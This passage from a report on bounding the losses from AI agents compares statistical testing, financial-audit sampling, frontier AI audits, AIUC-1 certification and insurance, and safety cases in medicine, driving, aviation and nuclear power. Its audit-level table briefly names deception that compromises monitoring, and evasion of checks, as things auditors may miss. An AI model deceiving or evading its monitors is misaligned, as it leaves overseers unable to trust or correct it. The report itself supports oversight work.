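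*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. For one of them, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, nine human experts estimated how much AI would help the attackers. Asking experts took weeks or months, so the researchers also had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five experts for all nine kinds of attack.

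The simulated experts' estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk sometimes differed by a factor of ten or more.

A percentile from such a simulation expresses a belief, though it can look like a confidence bound. An expert's 95% ranges contain the true value 95% of the time only if the expert is well calibrated, which nobody can check for events that have not happened. Murray and colleagues did test whether experts gave wider ranges when their guesses were further from the group's average, as one might expect if they allowed for being wrong. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, so some accounted for disagreement much more than others.

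According to Murray and colleagues, the simulated range also reflects only what experts don't know about the factors, "not run-to-run outcome variability". If 95% of the simulated losses are below $1 million, the experts are collectively 95% sure that the average annual loss is below $1 million. The result doesn't give the chance that next year's loss will exceed that amount, although the paper says the method produces claims of that form. The researchers acknowledge that the method probably underestimates risk when rare, extreme losses dominate, and recommend modelling those separately.

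Some surveys cover extreme losses directly. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, experts estimated the chance that at least one computer worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that the AI capability under study was widely available. The chance of an extreme loss within a year is the right quantity for someone worried about a bad year, but the study had few respondents and reports that all its estimates are highly uncertain.

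Multiplying uncertain estimates makes the result more uncertain. If each of four estimates could be off by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the product will typically be off by a factor of about nine. If all four errors go in the same direction, it can be off by a factor of 81. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current risk models assume the factors are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection.

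Jackson and colleagues, who include several SaferAI researchers, drew on a workshop with 22 experts. The participants suggested that many such models are effectively lower bounds, because they count the risk from only selected scenarios. Jackson and colleagues conclude that these models are less suitable for safety assurance, which needs an upper bound. They add that nobody has checked the models against the catastrophes they describe, and that waiting for those catastrophes to test them would defeat the models' purpose.

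Defenders of these models reply that decision-makers must act anyway, and that rough numbers are better than words such as "significant". Published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. The numbers can also be proved wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and none appears, its makers know they have to revise it. Jackson and colleagues add that two models can give different estimates of the total loss and still show that the same safeguard would reduce it most.

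This is a good reason to use the models to choose between safeguards. Murray and colleagues claim little more than that, and they advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now. But agreement about which safeguard is best doesn't show that losses will stay under any particular amount.

Bahadur and Savage's theorem shows that without a ceiling on losses, data cannot limit the mean loss, so any limit must come from an assumption about losses that nobody has observed. For the agent with access to the order database, that assumption might be an expert's estimate that a deletion happens once in 50 years, which gives an expected loss of $200,000 a year. The retailer would no longer need this estimate if it removed the agent's permission to delete records.

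## Can an audit, a certificate or an insurance policy support the claim?

Financial auditors regularly make the kind of statement the retailer wants. Suppose a company's books list $100 million of unpaid customer invoices. An auditor checks 150 sampled items and finds that none is worth less than its recorded amount. The auditor can then say, with 95% confidence, that the books overstate the invoices by at most $2 million.

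That is a dollar limit with a stated confidence level, and it took only 150 checks. The method, monetary-unit sampling, depends on conditions that a company's books meet but an AI product mostly doesn't.

### How auditors bound an error in dollars

The auditor samples dollars instead of invoices. The invoices total $100 million. The auditor counts through them from a random starting point, selects every 666,667th dollar, and checks the invoice containing each of the 150 selected dollars. A $60,000 invoice is therefore ten times as likely to be checked as a $6,000 one, and any invoice above $666,667 is certain to be checked.

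Let p be the share of dollars that belong to overstated invoices. The chance that all 150 sampled dollars miss them is about (1 − p)¹⁵⁰, the same formula as for clean test conversations. This chance drops to 5% when p is 1.98%, so the auditor can rule out any higher share with 95% confidence. An overstatement can't exceed the invoice's recorded amount, so the total overstatement is at most 1.98% of $100 million, or $1.98 million. To plan the sample size, auditors use the rule of three. Ciferi's version multiplies the book value by 3.00 and divides by the tolerable error, which gives a sample size of 150 here.

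If an invoice is only partly wrong, the auditor counts it as part of an error. Suppose one of the 150 invoices is recorded at $1,000 but is worth $930, an overstatement of 7%. A full error would raise the limit from $1.98 million to about $3.12 million. The auditor adds 7% of that difference, which gives about $2.06 million.

The National Academies' *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* credits this approach to Kenneth Stringer, who began looking for it in the late 1950s at the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells. Standard survey methods gave a margin of error of zero when a sample contained no errors, because such a sample has no variation. They also fail when errors are rare. In a simulation with samples of 100 items and errors in 1% of the books, an upper limit based on the bell curve was too low 48.5% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%. When the review appeared, nobody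 had proved that Stringer's limit always reaches its stated confidence if the sample contains errors, but simulations suggested that the limit was, if anything, higher than necessary.

Auditors can misread the confidence level just as AI buyers can. HighBond's *Evaluating errors in a monetary unit sample*, a manual for audit software, gives an example with an upper limit of $28,702.70 and states that there is "a 95% probability" that the actual error is no larger. As with the refund agent, the 95% is how often the method produces a limit that holds, which is different from the probability that this limit holds for these particular books.

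### Which conditions an AI product lacks

The auditor samples from a complete list of invoices, so each dollar has a known chance of selection. The retailer wants a limit on next year's losses, but nobody can draw a random sample from next year's conversations because they haven't happened yet.

Each invoice also has a maximum error, because the books can't overstate a $1,000 invoice by more than $1,000. The cost of an AI agent's mistake has no maximum unless engineers build one in. Even in accounting, the method doesn't cover errors that have no maximum. For example, the auditor can't select a debt that the company never recorded, because it has no dollars on the list.

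Finally, an auditor can usually establish the right answer by asking the customer what it owes or by inspecting documents, whereas an AI tester depends on a grader that may miss failures. Auditors can also miss errors, for example by accepting a forged document. The US audit standard, PCAOB's *AS 2315*, calls this nonsampling risk and treats it separately from sampling risk, the risk that a sample is unrepresentative. The 95% in the auditor's statement covers only sampling risk.

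The refund agent leaves one record that meets these conditions, the list of refunds it has paid. Suppose it paid $6 million last year. If the retailer samples 150 of those dollars, checks the refund each one belongs to against its warehouse and order records, and finds none that the policy forbids, it can say with 95% confidence that forbidden refunds cost at most about $119,000 last year. The earlier sample of 3,000 clean conversations supported a limit of $500,000. Sampling the payments gives a lower limit because it covers only cases where money left the company and doesn't require the assumption that every undetected failure cost $500. About 360 clean checks would bring the limit down to $50,000.

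This limit applies only to last year's recorded refunds. It excludes any promise the agent made that hasn't yet led to a payment, and it would hold next year only if the agent, its customers and its attackers stay much the same.

Financial auditors also rely on more than the sample. The *Financial Audit Manual* from GAO (2026), the US government's audit office, aims for 95% assurance from the audit as a whole. The checks need to provide only 63% assurance if the auditor judges that a serious misstatement is unlikely, 86% at medium risk and the full 95% at high risk. In the $100 million example, those levels take about 50, 100 and 150 clean items, so a favourable judgement about the company and its controls can replace two thirds of the sample. Auditors have decades of experience with accounting controls to support that judgement, but nobody has a comparable record for AI agents.

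GAO's manual is stricter about amounts the auditor leaves untested. Its template for adding up possible errors treats each one as 100% overstated. Applied to the refund agent, the same rule would count every conversation that had no chance of being sampled as a $500 loss.

### What auditors of AI developers examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors use confidential information to check the safety and security claims of companies with the most capable models. The auditors would examine much more than a sample of outputs, including the company's models and software, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. They would use evidence such as test logs, incident reports, records of who approved a release, and interviews with staff.

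Accountants distinguish between limited and reasonable assurance. With limited assurance, the auditor reports only that the work revealed no sign of a serious problem. Reasonable assurance takes more work and supports a stronger conclusion, that the company's claims are correct in all important respects. Brundage and colleagues extend this distinction to four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Length | Main access | What can still escape the auditor | Rough cost |
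|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | weeks to a few months | the model through its normal interface, and some internal information | any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | months | some of the system's internals, internal documents, staff interviews | problems outside the sampled areas, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | several years | all models, decisions and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | deception that compromises the monitoring itself | several million dollars a year |
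| AAL-4, very high | continuous | hardware checks and unannounced inspections as well | entirely new ways of evading checks | several million dollars a year |

When the proposal appeared in January 2026, auditors had run early pilots at AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible. They describe their cost figures as loose estimates.

None of the four levels includes a numerical confidence level, such as 95%, or a maximum failure rate. The example conclusion for AAL-1 is that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. A reader can't tell from this how often the system does assist, or how likely a three-week evaluation would be to detect it. Estimating that likelihood would require a positive control, as it would for a red team.

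The assurance levels also measure how far to trust the auditor's conclusion, not how safe the company is. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. An assurance level therefore works much like a confidence level, and somebody still has to supply the limit on failures or losses.

An audit can, however, test the assumptions behind a vendor's bound. Suppose the vendor of the refund agent reports 3,000 clean test conversations. A buyer can't tell whether the vendor ran the test ten times and published the best run, or whether it tested the version it now sells. At AAL-2, auditors would repeat some of the company's own tests, look for selective reporting, and confirm that the tested model is the one in use. If they also checked how the vendor drew the conversations and how many failures its grader misses, the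 buyer would have much better reason to believe the 0.1% bound, though the bound would still come from the 3,000 conversations.

Some legislators have begun to require audits, as in Illinois's SB 315. A required audit produces a bound on risk only if someone also sets a measurable limit and the auditor tests against it. Otherwise, a company could comply by showing that it followed its own procedures.

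Audit findings expire, as bounds from testing do. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold.

### AIUC-1 and the ElevenLabs policy

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up in San Francisco, combines an audit, a certificate and insurance for AI agents, a plan Fortune (2025) reported when the company launched. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists two AIUC staff, including co-founder Rajiv Dattani, among its many authors.

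AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 requirements, according to Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. They cover safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, and the auditing firms Schellman and BSI describe how the work is divided:

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Write the standard | AIUC |
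| Accredit the auditors | AIUC |
| Help the vendor fix gaps before the test | AIUC |
| Run the technical tests | AIUC |
| Review controls and evidence, and write the report | an accredited auditor that the vendor chooses, such as Schellman or BSI |
| Issue the certificate | AIUC |
| Sell the insurance | AIUC, with other insurers |

Sensiba, another auditing firm, says the auditors must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs as well as written policies. But CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists two requirements that vendors can meet if they "implement or document" guardrails against catastrophic misuse and cyberattacks, and Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society requirements.

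In February 2026, ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, became the first company with an insurance policy for such agents backed by AIUC-1. AIUC's announcement, *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026), says certification involves "more than 5,000 adversarial simulations" across the six areas, modelled on documented AI failures. It says the results "proved the robustness" of the product but doesn't give the number of failures, the pass mark, the policy limit, the exclusions or the insurers' names.

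The number of tests seems to vary between certificates. Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent, mentions more than a thousand risk scenarios, and IT Brief UK reports more than 2,000 for the software company UiPath. The next table shows the strongest claim that this many tests could support. It is hypothetical because it assumes independent tests, a perfect grader and no failures, and none of these announcements supports all three assumptions.

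| Clean tests | Upper bound, all areas together | Upper bound for each area, if split evenly over six |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 1.8% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 0.90% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 0.36% |

A buyer who cares about one area, such as leaks of personal data, needs the figures in the last column. With 5,000 tests, each area gets about 833, and its bound is six times as high as the pooled one. If the buyer wants 95% confidence that all six bounds hold at once, each rises to about 0.57%.

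Even the pooled 0.06% would mean many failures at ElevenLabs' scale. AIUC says the company's platform powers more than three million agents. If each had one conversation a day and failed at that rate, there would be about 1,800 failures a day. The real figure could be much lower or higher, because the attacks tested were modelled on past incidents. They are not a random sample of customers' calls, and they don't test what a new attacker might invent.

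The certificate may also cover a different agent from the one the buyer uses. According to Zeltser, AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", and the vendor decides which agent, tools and data flows to submit. A vendor could get the refund agent certified without its payment tool, the only component that can lose the retailer $500. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which version and tools the audit covered, and to ask for the latest results from the quarterly retests AIUC runs between annual audits.

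### AIUC's conflict of interest

Zack Korman, cited by Zeltser, argues that AIUC's combination of roles creates a conflict of interest at every step. A company that sells both the certificate and the insurance that depends on it earns more when more vendors pass. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings, where bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds. That arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Vendors also choose their own auditors, so an auditor with a reputation for strictness may lose business.

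AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money when a certified agent causes a loss. This does distinguish AIUC from a rating agency, which doesn't pay when a bond it rated highly defaults. The strength of the incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. AIUC announced that "leading insurers" offer the ElevenLabs policy, but didn't explain how it and the insurers share the losses. AIUC also has no direct financial stake in harm that the policy excludes or that exceeds the policy's limit. For rare, severe failures, it could collect fees and premiums for years before the first large claim.

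AIUC could answer much of the criticism by publishing its results. With the number of tests and failures in each area, the version tested and the grader's error rates, buyers could calculate a bound themselves and would not have to trust AIUC's motives as much.

### Why insurance cover is not a bound

A policy limit caps only the insurer's payment, so the harm can exceed it. The version of the refund agent with one hidden fault costs the retailer $10 million in 1 year out of 200. If the retailer buys a policy with a $1 million limit, it still bears $9 million of the loss in the bad year.

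A low premium doesn't show that the risk is low either. The retailer's expected loss from this fault is $50,000 a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $5,000 a year because its payout is capped at $1 million. The insurer could charge $10,000, twice what it expects to pay, and the retailer might take the low price as a sign that the agent is safe.

The insurer also doesn't need a statistical bound to set that price. It can start from a rough estimate, add a margin for uncertainty, keep the coverage limit low, and raise the premium next year if claims are high. A new insurer might even charge too little to win customers. At most, the premium indicates what the insurer expects to pay on average.

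Insurers normally rely on losses averaging out across many customers, but common-cause failure prevents this. If 1,000 retailers use the same agent and buy the same policy, the insurer collects $10 million a year in premiums. When the fault appears, it owes $1 billion, which is a hundred years of premiums. Unless it has large reserves or has passed the risk on to other insurers, the retailers may not receive even their $1 million each. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, AIUC's study of the market, warns that losses could be correlated in this way because many agents depend on a few companies' models.

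Insurance can still bound the retailer's own loss if the product's losses are already capped. The payment system's limit of $25,000 a day caps forbidden refunds at about $9.1 million a year. If a policy covers all of that except the first $100,000, the retailer loses at most $100,000 plus the premium, however often the agent fails. This bound holds only if the policy covers every way the agent could make a forbidden refund and the insurer is able to pay.

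### Exclusions and "silent" cover

Insurance policies often don't make clear whether they cover AI. Insurers call cover "silent" when the policy neither includes nor excludes a risk. The AIUC study, published in July 2026 with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent cover and largely unpriced. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that this exposure is concentrated in cyber insurance, general liability, directors' liability, and cover for errors by technology companies.

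If the estimate is right, most existing insurance cover is not evidence that AI agents are safe, because insurers didn't consider agents when they set the premiums.

Some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new AI policies, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. AIUC does sell such policies, so readers have reason to want an independent check of its 90% figure. Dattani replied that legal liability had held back the use of AI at larger companies, and that businesses "cannot adopt AI unless they know the risk has been quantified and managed". That explains why customers might want the product, but it isn't evidence for the 90% figure.

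Insurers' behaviour is better evidence that silent cover worries them. Rosanes cites research by the broker Willis, which found that professional liability insurers moved from silent cover towards either explicit AI terms or absolute exclusions between January 2025 and January 2026. In January 2026, a standard form from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy wording in the US, also gave insurers a way to exclude bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI from general liability policies.

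The broadest exclusions leave little cover. The blog tianpan.co (2026) describes "absolute AI" clauses, which rule out every claim that can be traced to AI in some way, even if AI played only a minor part. Under such a clause, the retailer could have a $10 million policy and receive nothing for a forbidden refund. According to the blog, these clauses follow a familiar pattern in which insurers exclude a risk until they can price it.

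Even without an exclusion, the parties may dispute who is responsible. If the refund agent pays a fraudster, the retailer may blame the vendor's model, and the vendor may reply that the retailer gave the agent too much access. Their insurers could argue over whether the loss was a crime, a cyberattack or a professional error. Rosanes expects similar disputes over cases like that of the engineering firm Arup, where an employee transferred about $25 million in 2024 to criminals who had impersonated the firm's executives on video calls. Insurers could disagree about whether the transfer was voluntary.

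The AIUC study is cautious about pricing because agents' capabilities appear to be growing faster than their reliability, and it argues that traditional actuarial models will struggle to keep up with the technology. It still considers explicit AI cover with limits in the billions achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates on incident data, standards and monitoring. Such limits would cover only a small part of the roughly $100 billion in direct damage that, according to PYMNTS, the study estimates one AI catastrophe could cause. For catastrophes, the study suggests other arrangements, such as a mutual insurer owned by the developers of the most advanced models, or government backing.

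### Cover that depends on measured performance

Some insurance is tied more closely to what a product does. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, sells aiSure, which covers AI products that fail to perform as promised. PYMNTS also mentions insurance that Lloyd's of London introduced in 2025 for losses from AI hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

A policy that pays when measured performance falls below a promised level gives the insurer a direct financial interest in the failure rate. For example, the vendor might promise that the refund agent fails in at most 0.1% of conversations. Every quarter, an independent grader would check a random sample of 3,000 conversations, and the insurer would pay the retailer $200,000 if the grader found at least seven failures.

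| True failure rate | Chance of a payment each quarter | Insurer's expected payment per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.4% | $6,700 |
| 0.3% | 79% | $159,000 |

An insurer would lose heavily if it trusted the vendor and charged $10,000 a quarter when the true failure rate was 0.3%, so it has good reason to test the agent before selling the policy. The premium is therefore better evidence of the failure rate than the premium for an ordinary liability policy. A buyer who knows the premium, the trigger and the sampling method can estimate the failure rate the insurer expects.

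That expectation is still a belief, and the insurer can revise it at each renewal. The payment also needn't match the loss. At a failure rate of 0.3%, a quarter's 250,000 conversations would include about 750 forbidden refunds, costing up to $375,000, but the policy pays $200,000. In about one in five quarters, the sample would contain fewer than seven failures and the retailer would receive nothing.

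## Have other industries bounded the risk of a product this way?

Makers of medical tests, aircraft and nuclear reactors had to argue that their products' failure rates were low long before anyone sold AI agents. Self-driving cars are a newer case, with a large public record. The four industries differ mainly in how strict the limit on failures is.

| Product | The limit | The evidence | What testing could not supply |
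|---|---|---|---|
| AI that screens for diabetic eye disease | finds more than 75% of cases | a trial with 900 patients | the effect on patients' sight |
| Self-driving cars | fewer deaths than human drivers, who cause about 1 per 100 million miles | 270 million miles with no human driver | a bound on deaths before launch |
| Aviation software | 1 catastrophic failure in a billion hours | design rules, reviews and tests | the failure rate itself |
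| Nuclear protection systems | 1 failure in 1,000 or 10,000 emergencies | thousands of simulated emergencies | proof that the simulations match real emergencies |

### Medical AI and the IDx-DR trial

IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina and decides, without a doctor, whether a person with diabetes has more than mild retinopathy, which is retinal damage that can cause blindness. In 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind that decision.

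The researchers set the limits in advance, with advice from the FDA. The system had to show that it detected more than 75% of diseased patients (sensitivity) and cleared more than 77.5% of healthy ones (specificity). For each limit, they allowed a 2.5% chance of passing a system that didn't meet it. IDx paid for the trial, but a contractor locked the software beforehand and denied the company access to it until the data were final. Specialists at an independent centre graded separate, higher-quality images of the same eyes without seeing the AI's answers.

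| | Limit | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

Both lower limits exceeded the preset goals, so the trial does establish a bound. Abràmoff and colleagues also write that the system's sensitivity exceeded 85%, but only the estimate did. The data support the claim that the system misses at most 18.2% of cases like those in the trial, not at most 15%.

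The trial also accounted for 40 participants who had no completed grading from the specialists. When the researchers assumed that the AI was wrong about all 40, the sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with a lower limit of 76.7%, which still passed.

A trial of this size was enough because the limit was loose. The AI missed 25 of 198 diseased patients, or about 1 in 8. Showing a miss rate below 0.1%, the limit used for the refund agent, would take 2,995 diseased patients with no misses. At the trial's disease rate, that means enrolling about 12,500 people. The task also suited a trial because it was fixed, the researchers could recruit from a defined population, and patients don't try to fool the test.

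Even so, the result depends on how the system is tested. An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset, so the miss rate was about four times higher in ordinary clinics. In a Dutch study that *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* summarises, IDx-DR's sensitivity for the same patients was 91% under one grading standard and 68% under another. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* found that sensitivity and specificity both dropped once the researchers counted patients whose images were missing or unreadable.

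Updates raise a further problem, because the original trial tested an earlier version of the product. Innolitics' *K213037*, a copy of an FDA record from 2022, shows that the manufacturer tested version 2.3 on data from the original trial and got a sensitivity of 87.7%. This was possible because the photographs had been stored, so the new version could be tested on the same cases. However, a test on old photographs can't show whether today's patients are different, and its result would be too favourable if the manufacturer had used the errors from the first trial to guide its changes.

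Diagnostic accuracy is also only an indirect measure of harm. According to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, most evidence on AI eye screening measures how well it diagnoses rather than what happens to patients. The trial bounds the share of cases missed, but how many people lose their sight as a result also depends on how severe those cases are and when somebody else finds them. The AI detected 37 of the 38 patients whose sight was in danger, which is encouraging, but with so few patients the lower confidence limit on the detection rate is only 86%.

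### Self-driving cars and the miles they need

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that their death rate is no higher than the US rate. That rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

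A fleet that sometimes has fatal crashes needs to drive many more miles. If its true death rate were 20% below the human rate, it would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating any improvement. Injuries are easier to bound because they are about 70 times as common as deaths, and 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before launch.

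Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service, has since driven most of its miles after launch, with paying passengers. On its safety pages, it compares its crash rates over 220.6 million miles without a human driver, up to March 2026, with those of human drivers in the same areas. The table shows the approximate number of crashes that Waymo's figures imply. The intervals are calculated with the exact Poisson method, assuming the human rate is known.

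| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 156 | 863 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag deployment | 66 | 371 | 82% | 77% to 86% |
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 50 | 94% | 83% to 99% |

Chance can't explain these reductions. Waymo could show them with far fewer than billions of miles because they are around 80% or 90%, rather than RAND's 20%, and larger differences take fewer miles to detect.

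The results for single cities are much weaker. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where its cars had driven 5.4 million miles. Human drivers would have had only about one such crash over that distance, so zero crashes is compatible with a rate three times the human rate. Zero crashes in Austin doesn't rule out the human rate either. Human drivers would have had about eight in Los Angeles, so zero crashes there is enough to show a rate less than half the human rate.

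The confidence intervals account only for chance variation, and the human crash rates need adjusting to be comparable with Waymo's. Waymo must report even minor contact, while about 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to compensate. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 73%, which is outside the interval of 79% to 85%. Waymo acknowledges that the correction has no simple confidence interval and may differ between cities. The comparison also adjusts for where the cars drive, but not for the time of day.

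Other evidence depends less on police reports. Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, and Waymo studied insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage figures. This method can't measure crash rates, but the findings are consistent with Waymo's large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

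Deaths are still too rare to bound well, and Waymo's comparison counts them together with serious injuries. In September 2026, Waymo extended its record to 270 million miles, almost exactly the distance RAND had calculated. Even with no deaths, that record would only just support the claim that Waymo's death rate is no higher than the human rate. The required distance rises to 435 million miles with one death and 578 million with two.

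That is within reach. If Waymo's true death rate is a fifth of the human rate, the fleet has an 87% chance of at most two deaths in 578 million miles. It could reach that total in about a year and a half at its recent pace of 50 million miles a quarter. But the figure of 1.09 covers every kind of road in the country, and Waymo advises against using national averages. Quartz (2026) mentions analysts' objection that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance. A fair test would compare Waymo's death rate with the human rate on those roads.

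The bound would also describe only Waymo's past performance. Waymo is moving to a sixth-generation system, a new car model and new cities, so its record combines different versions of the product in different places. A retailer that updates its refund agent every month would have the same problem, with far less data on each version.

### Aviation software and a billion hours

Aviation has the strictest limit of the four. A critical function such as flight control may fail catastrophically at most once in a billion hours. Demonstrating that by testing would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, which is 342,000 years for one computer or 342 years for a thousand.

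Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA researchers, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical shortcut avoids this. One proposed shortcut was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, and testing each version for 300,000 hours without a failure would seem to be enough.

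The main weakness of this method is its assumption that the programs fail independently. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so their programs can fail together. To rule out a shared fault that occurs once in a billion hours, engineers would have to test the versions together for 3 billion hours, as long as they would test a single program. They save time only if they leave the assumption unchecked. A vendor who runs two AI models side by side and multiplies their failure rates also assumes that the models fail independently.

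In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian reasoning. Suppose an observer starts with no information, treating all failure rates as equally plausible, and then sees a system run for t hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is

t/(t + s).

When s equals t, this is one half. A system with a clean record of 1,000 hours has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000, but only a one in a million chance of surviving the next billion. Anyone who is much more confident than that must have some other basis for it, such as knowledge of the design. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that such knowledge is valuable, but doubted that anyone could turn it into a figure as extreme as one in a billion.

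Certification therefore relies on how engineers build the software. The DO-178 standard requires them to trace every requirement through to the code and the tests. For the most critical software, the tests must show that each condition in every decision can change the outcome by itself. The limit of one in a billion determines how strict this process must be, but nobody measures the software's failure rate against it.

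Levy and Perl write that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified this way. Their source is from 2011, before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. In both, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The software did what its requirements specified, so the claim may still be literally true. But the requirements were dangerous, and checking code against requirements does not protect against that.

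AI products can't easily borrow this process because, as Levy and Perl point out, nobody can trace a refund policy to particular numbers inside a neural network. But engineers could write and check the ordinary code around the agent, such as the payment system's $500 limit, much as they would aviation software.

### Nuclear protection systems and prior belief

A nuclear protection system shuts down the reactor when a measurement such as temperature or pressure reaches a dangerous level. Engineers express its reliability as failures per demand, where a demand is an occasion when the system needs to act. A typical target for a computer-based system is at most 1 failure in 1,000 or 10,000 demands.

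That target is modest enough to test. To show with 99% confidence that the system fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, engineers need 4,603 simulated emergencies without a failure. For 1 in 10,000, they need about 46,050. A computer can run that many because each one is a short sequence of sensor readings with a known right answer. If a test fails and the engineers change the software, they have to restart the count from zero.

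A modest target can be acceptable because emergencies are rare and the protection system isn't the only safeguard. If a reactor needs to shut down once a year, a system that fails in 1 of 1,000 demands will fail about once in 1,000 years. A second system built on a different principle can cover many of those failures, but you can multiply the two failure rates only if the systems fail independently. The refund agent's owner could likewise accept a higher failure rate from the model because separate payment controls limit the damage.

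Engineers can't establish from the tests that the simulated emergencies resemble real ones, but they know reactor physics well enough to make a good case that they do. A retailer has no comparable theory of what customers will type.

Conservative Bayesian inference also lets engineers count what they know from building and checking the system before the first test. It searches for the least favourable belief consistent with what an assessor is willing to state. Researchers have also applied it to self-driving cars, with the death rate from human driving as the limit, according to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025).

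In RAND's example, the required mileage depends heavily on the assessor's stated belief. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. By this method, about 76 million miles without a death would make the assessor 95% sure that the car is no worse than a human driver. If the assessor started out only 50% sure, it would take about 300 million miles, which is more than the 275 million that RAND calculated with no prior belief. The lower mileage depends entirely on the assessor's initial 90% confidence, so regulators would need to examine the engineering evidence for that number as closely as the mileage.

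Developers also combine belief with experience by starting small and expanding only while nothing goes wrong. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* describes how Bishop and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to limit the risk at each step of this process, which they call "confidence bootstrapping". They argue that this gradual expansion is inevitable because any claim of extreme reliability has a real chance of being wrong.

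Littlewood and Strigini's formula shows why the steps should be small. After 100 million clean miles, the chance of another 10 million clean miles is 91%, but the chance of another 100 million is only 50%. The retailer could start the refund agent with 3,000 conversations. If a careful check finds no forbidden refunds, the failure rate is below 0.1% at 95% confidence, so the expected loss over 30,000 more conversations like those would be at most $15,000. The retailer could afford to be wrong at that scale, and the larger sample would then support a tighter bound.

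### Levy and Perl's plan to bring the aviation model to AI

Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set a numerical limit, which they take from aviation. Engineers would then test against it using RoMA, a statistical tool that Levy had developed earlier with colleagues.

For an image classifier, RoMA works as follows:

1. Take one image that the network classifies correctly and make many slightly altered copies, for example with random glare.
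2. For each copy, record how confident the network is in its best wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the bell curve. If they don't, apply a mathematical transformation and check again.
4. Use the curve to calculate how often the score would be high enough to count as a failure.

A second tool, gRoMA, repeats this for a random sample of images, averages the results and adds a margin of error.

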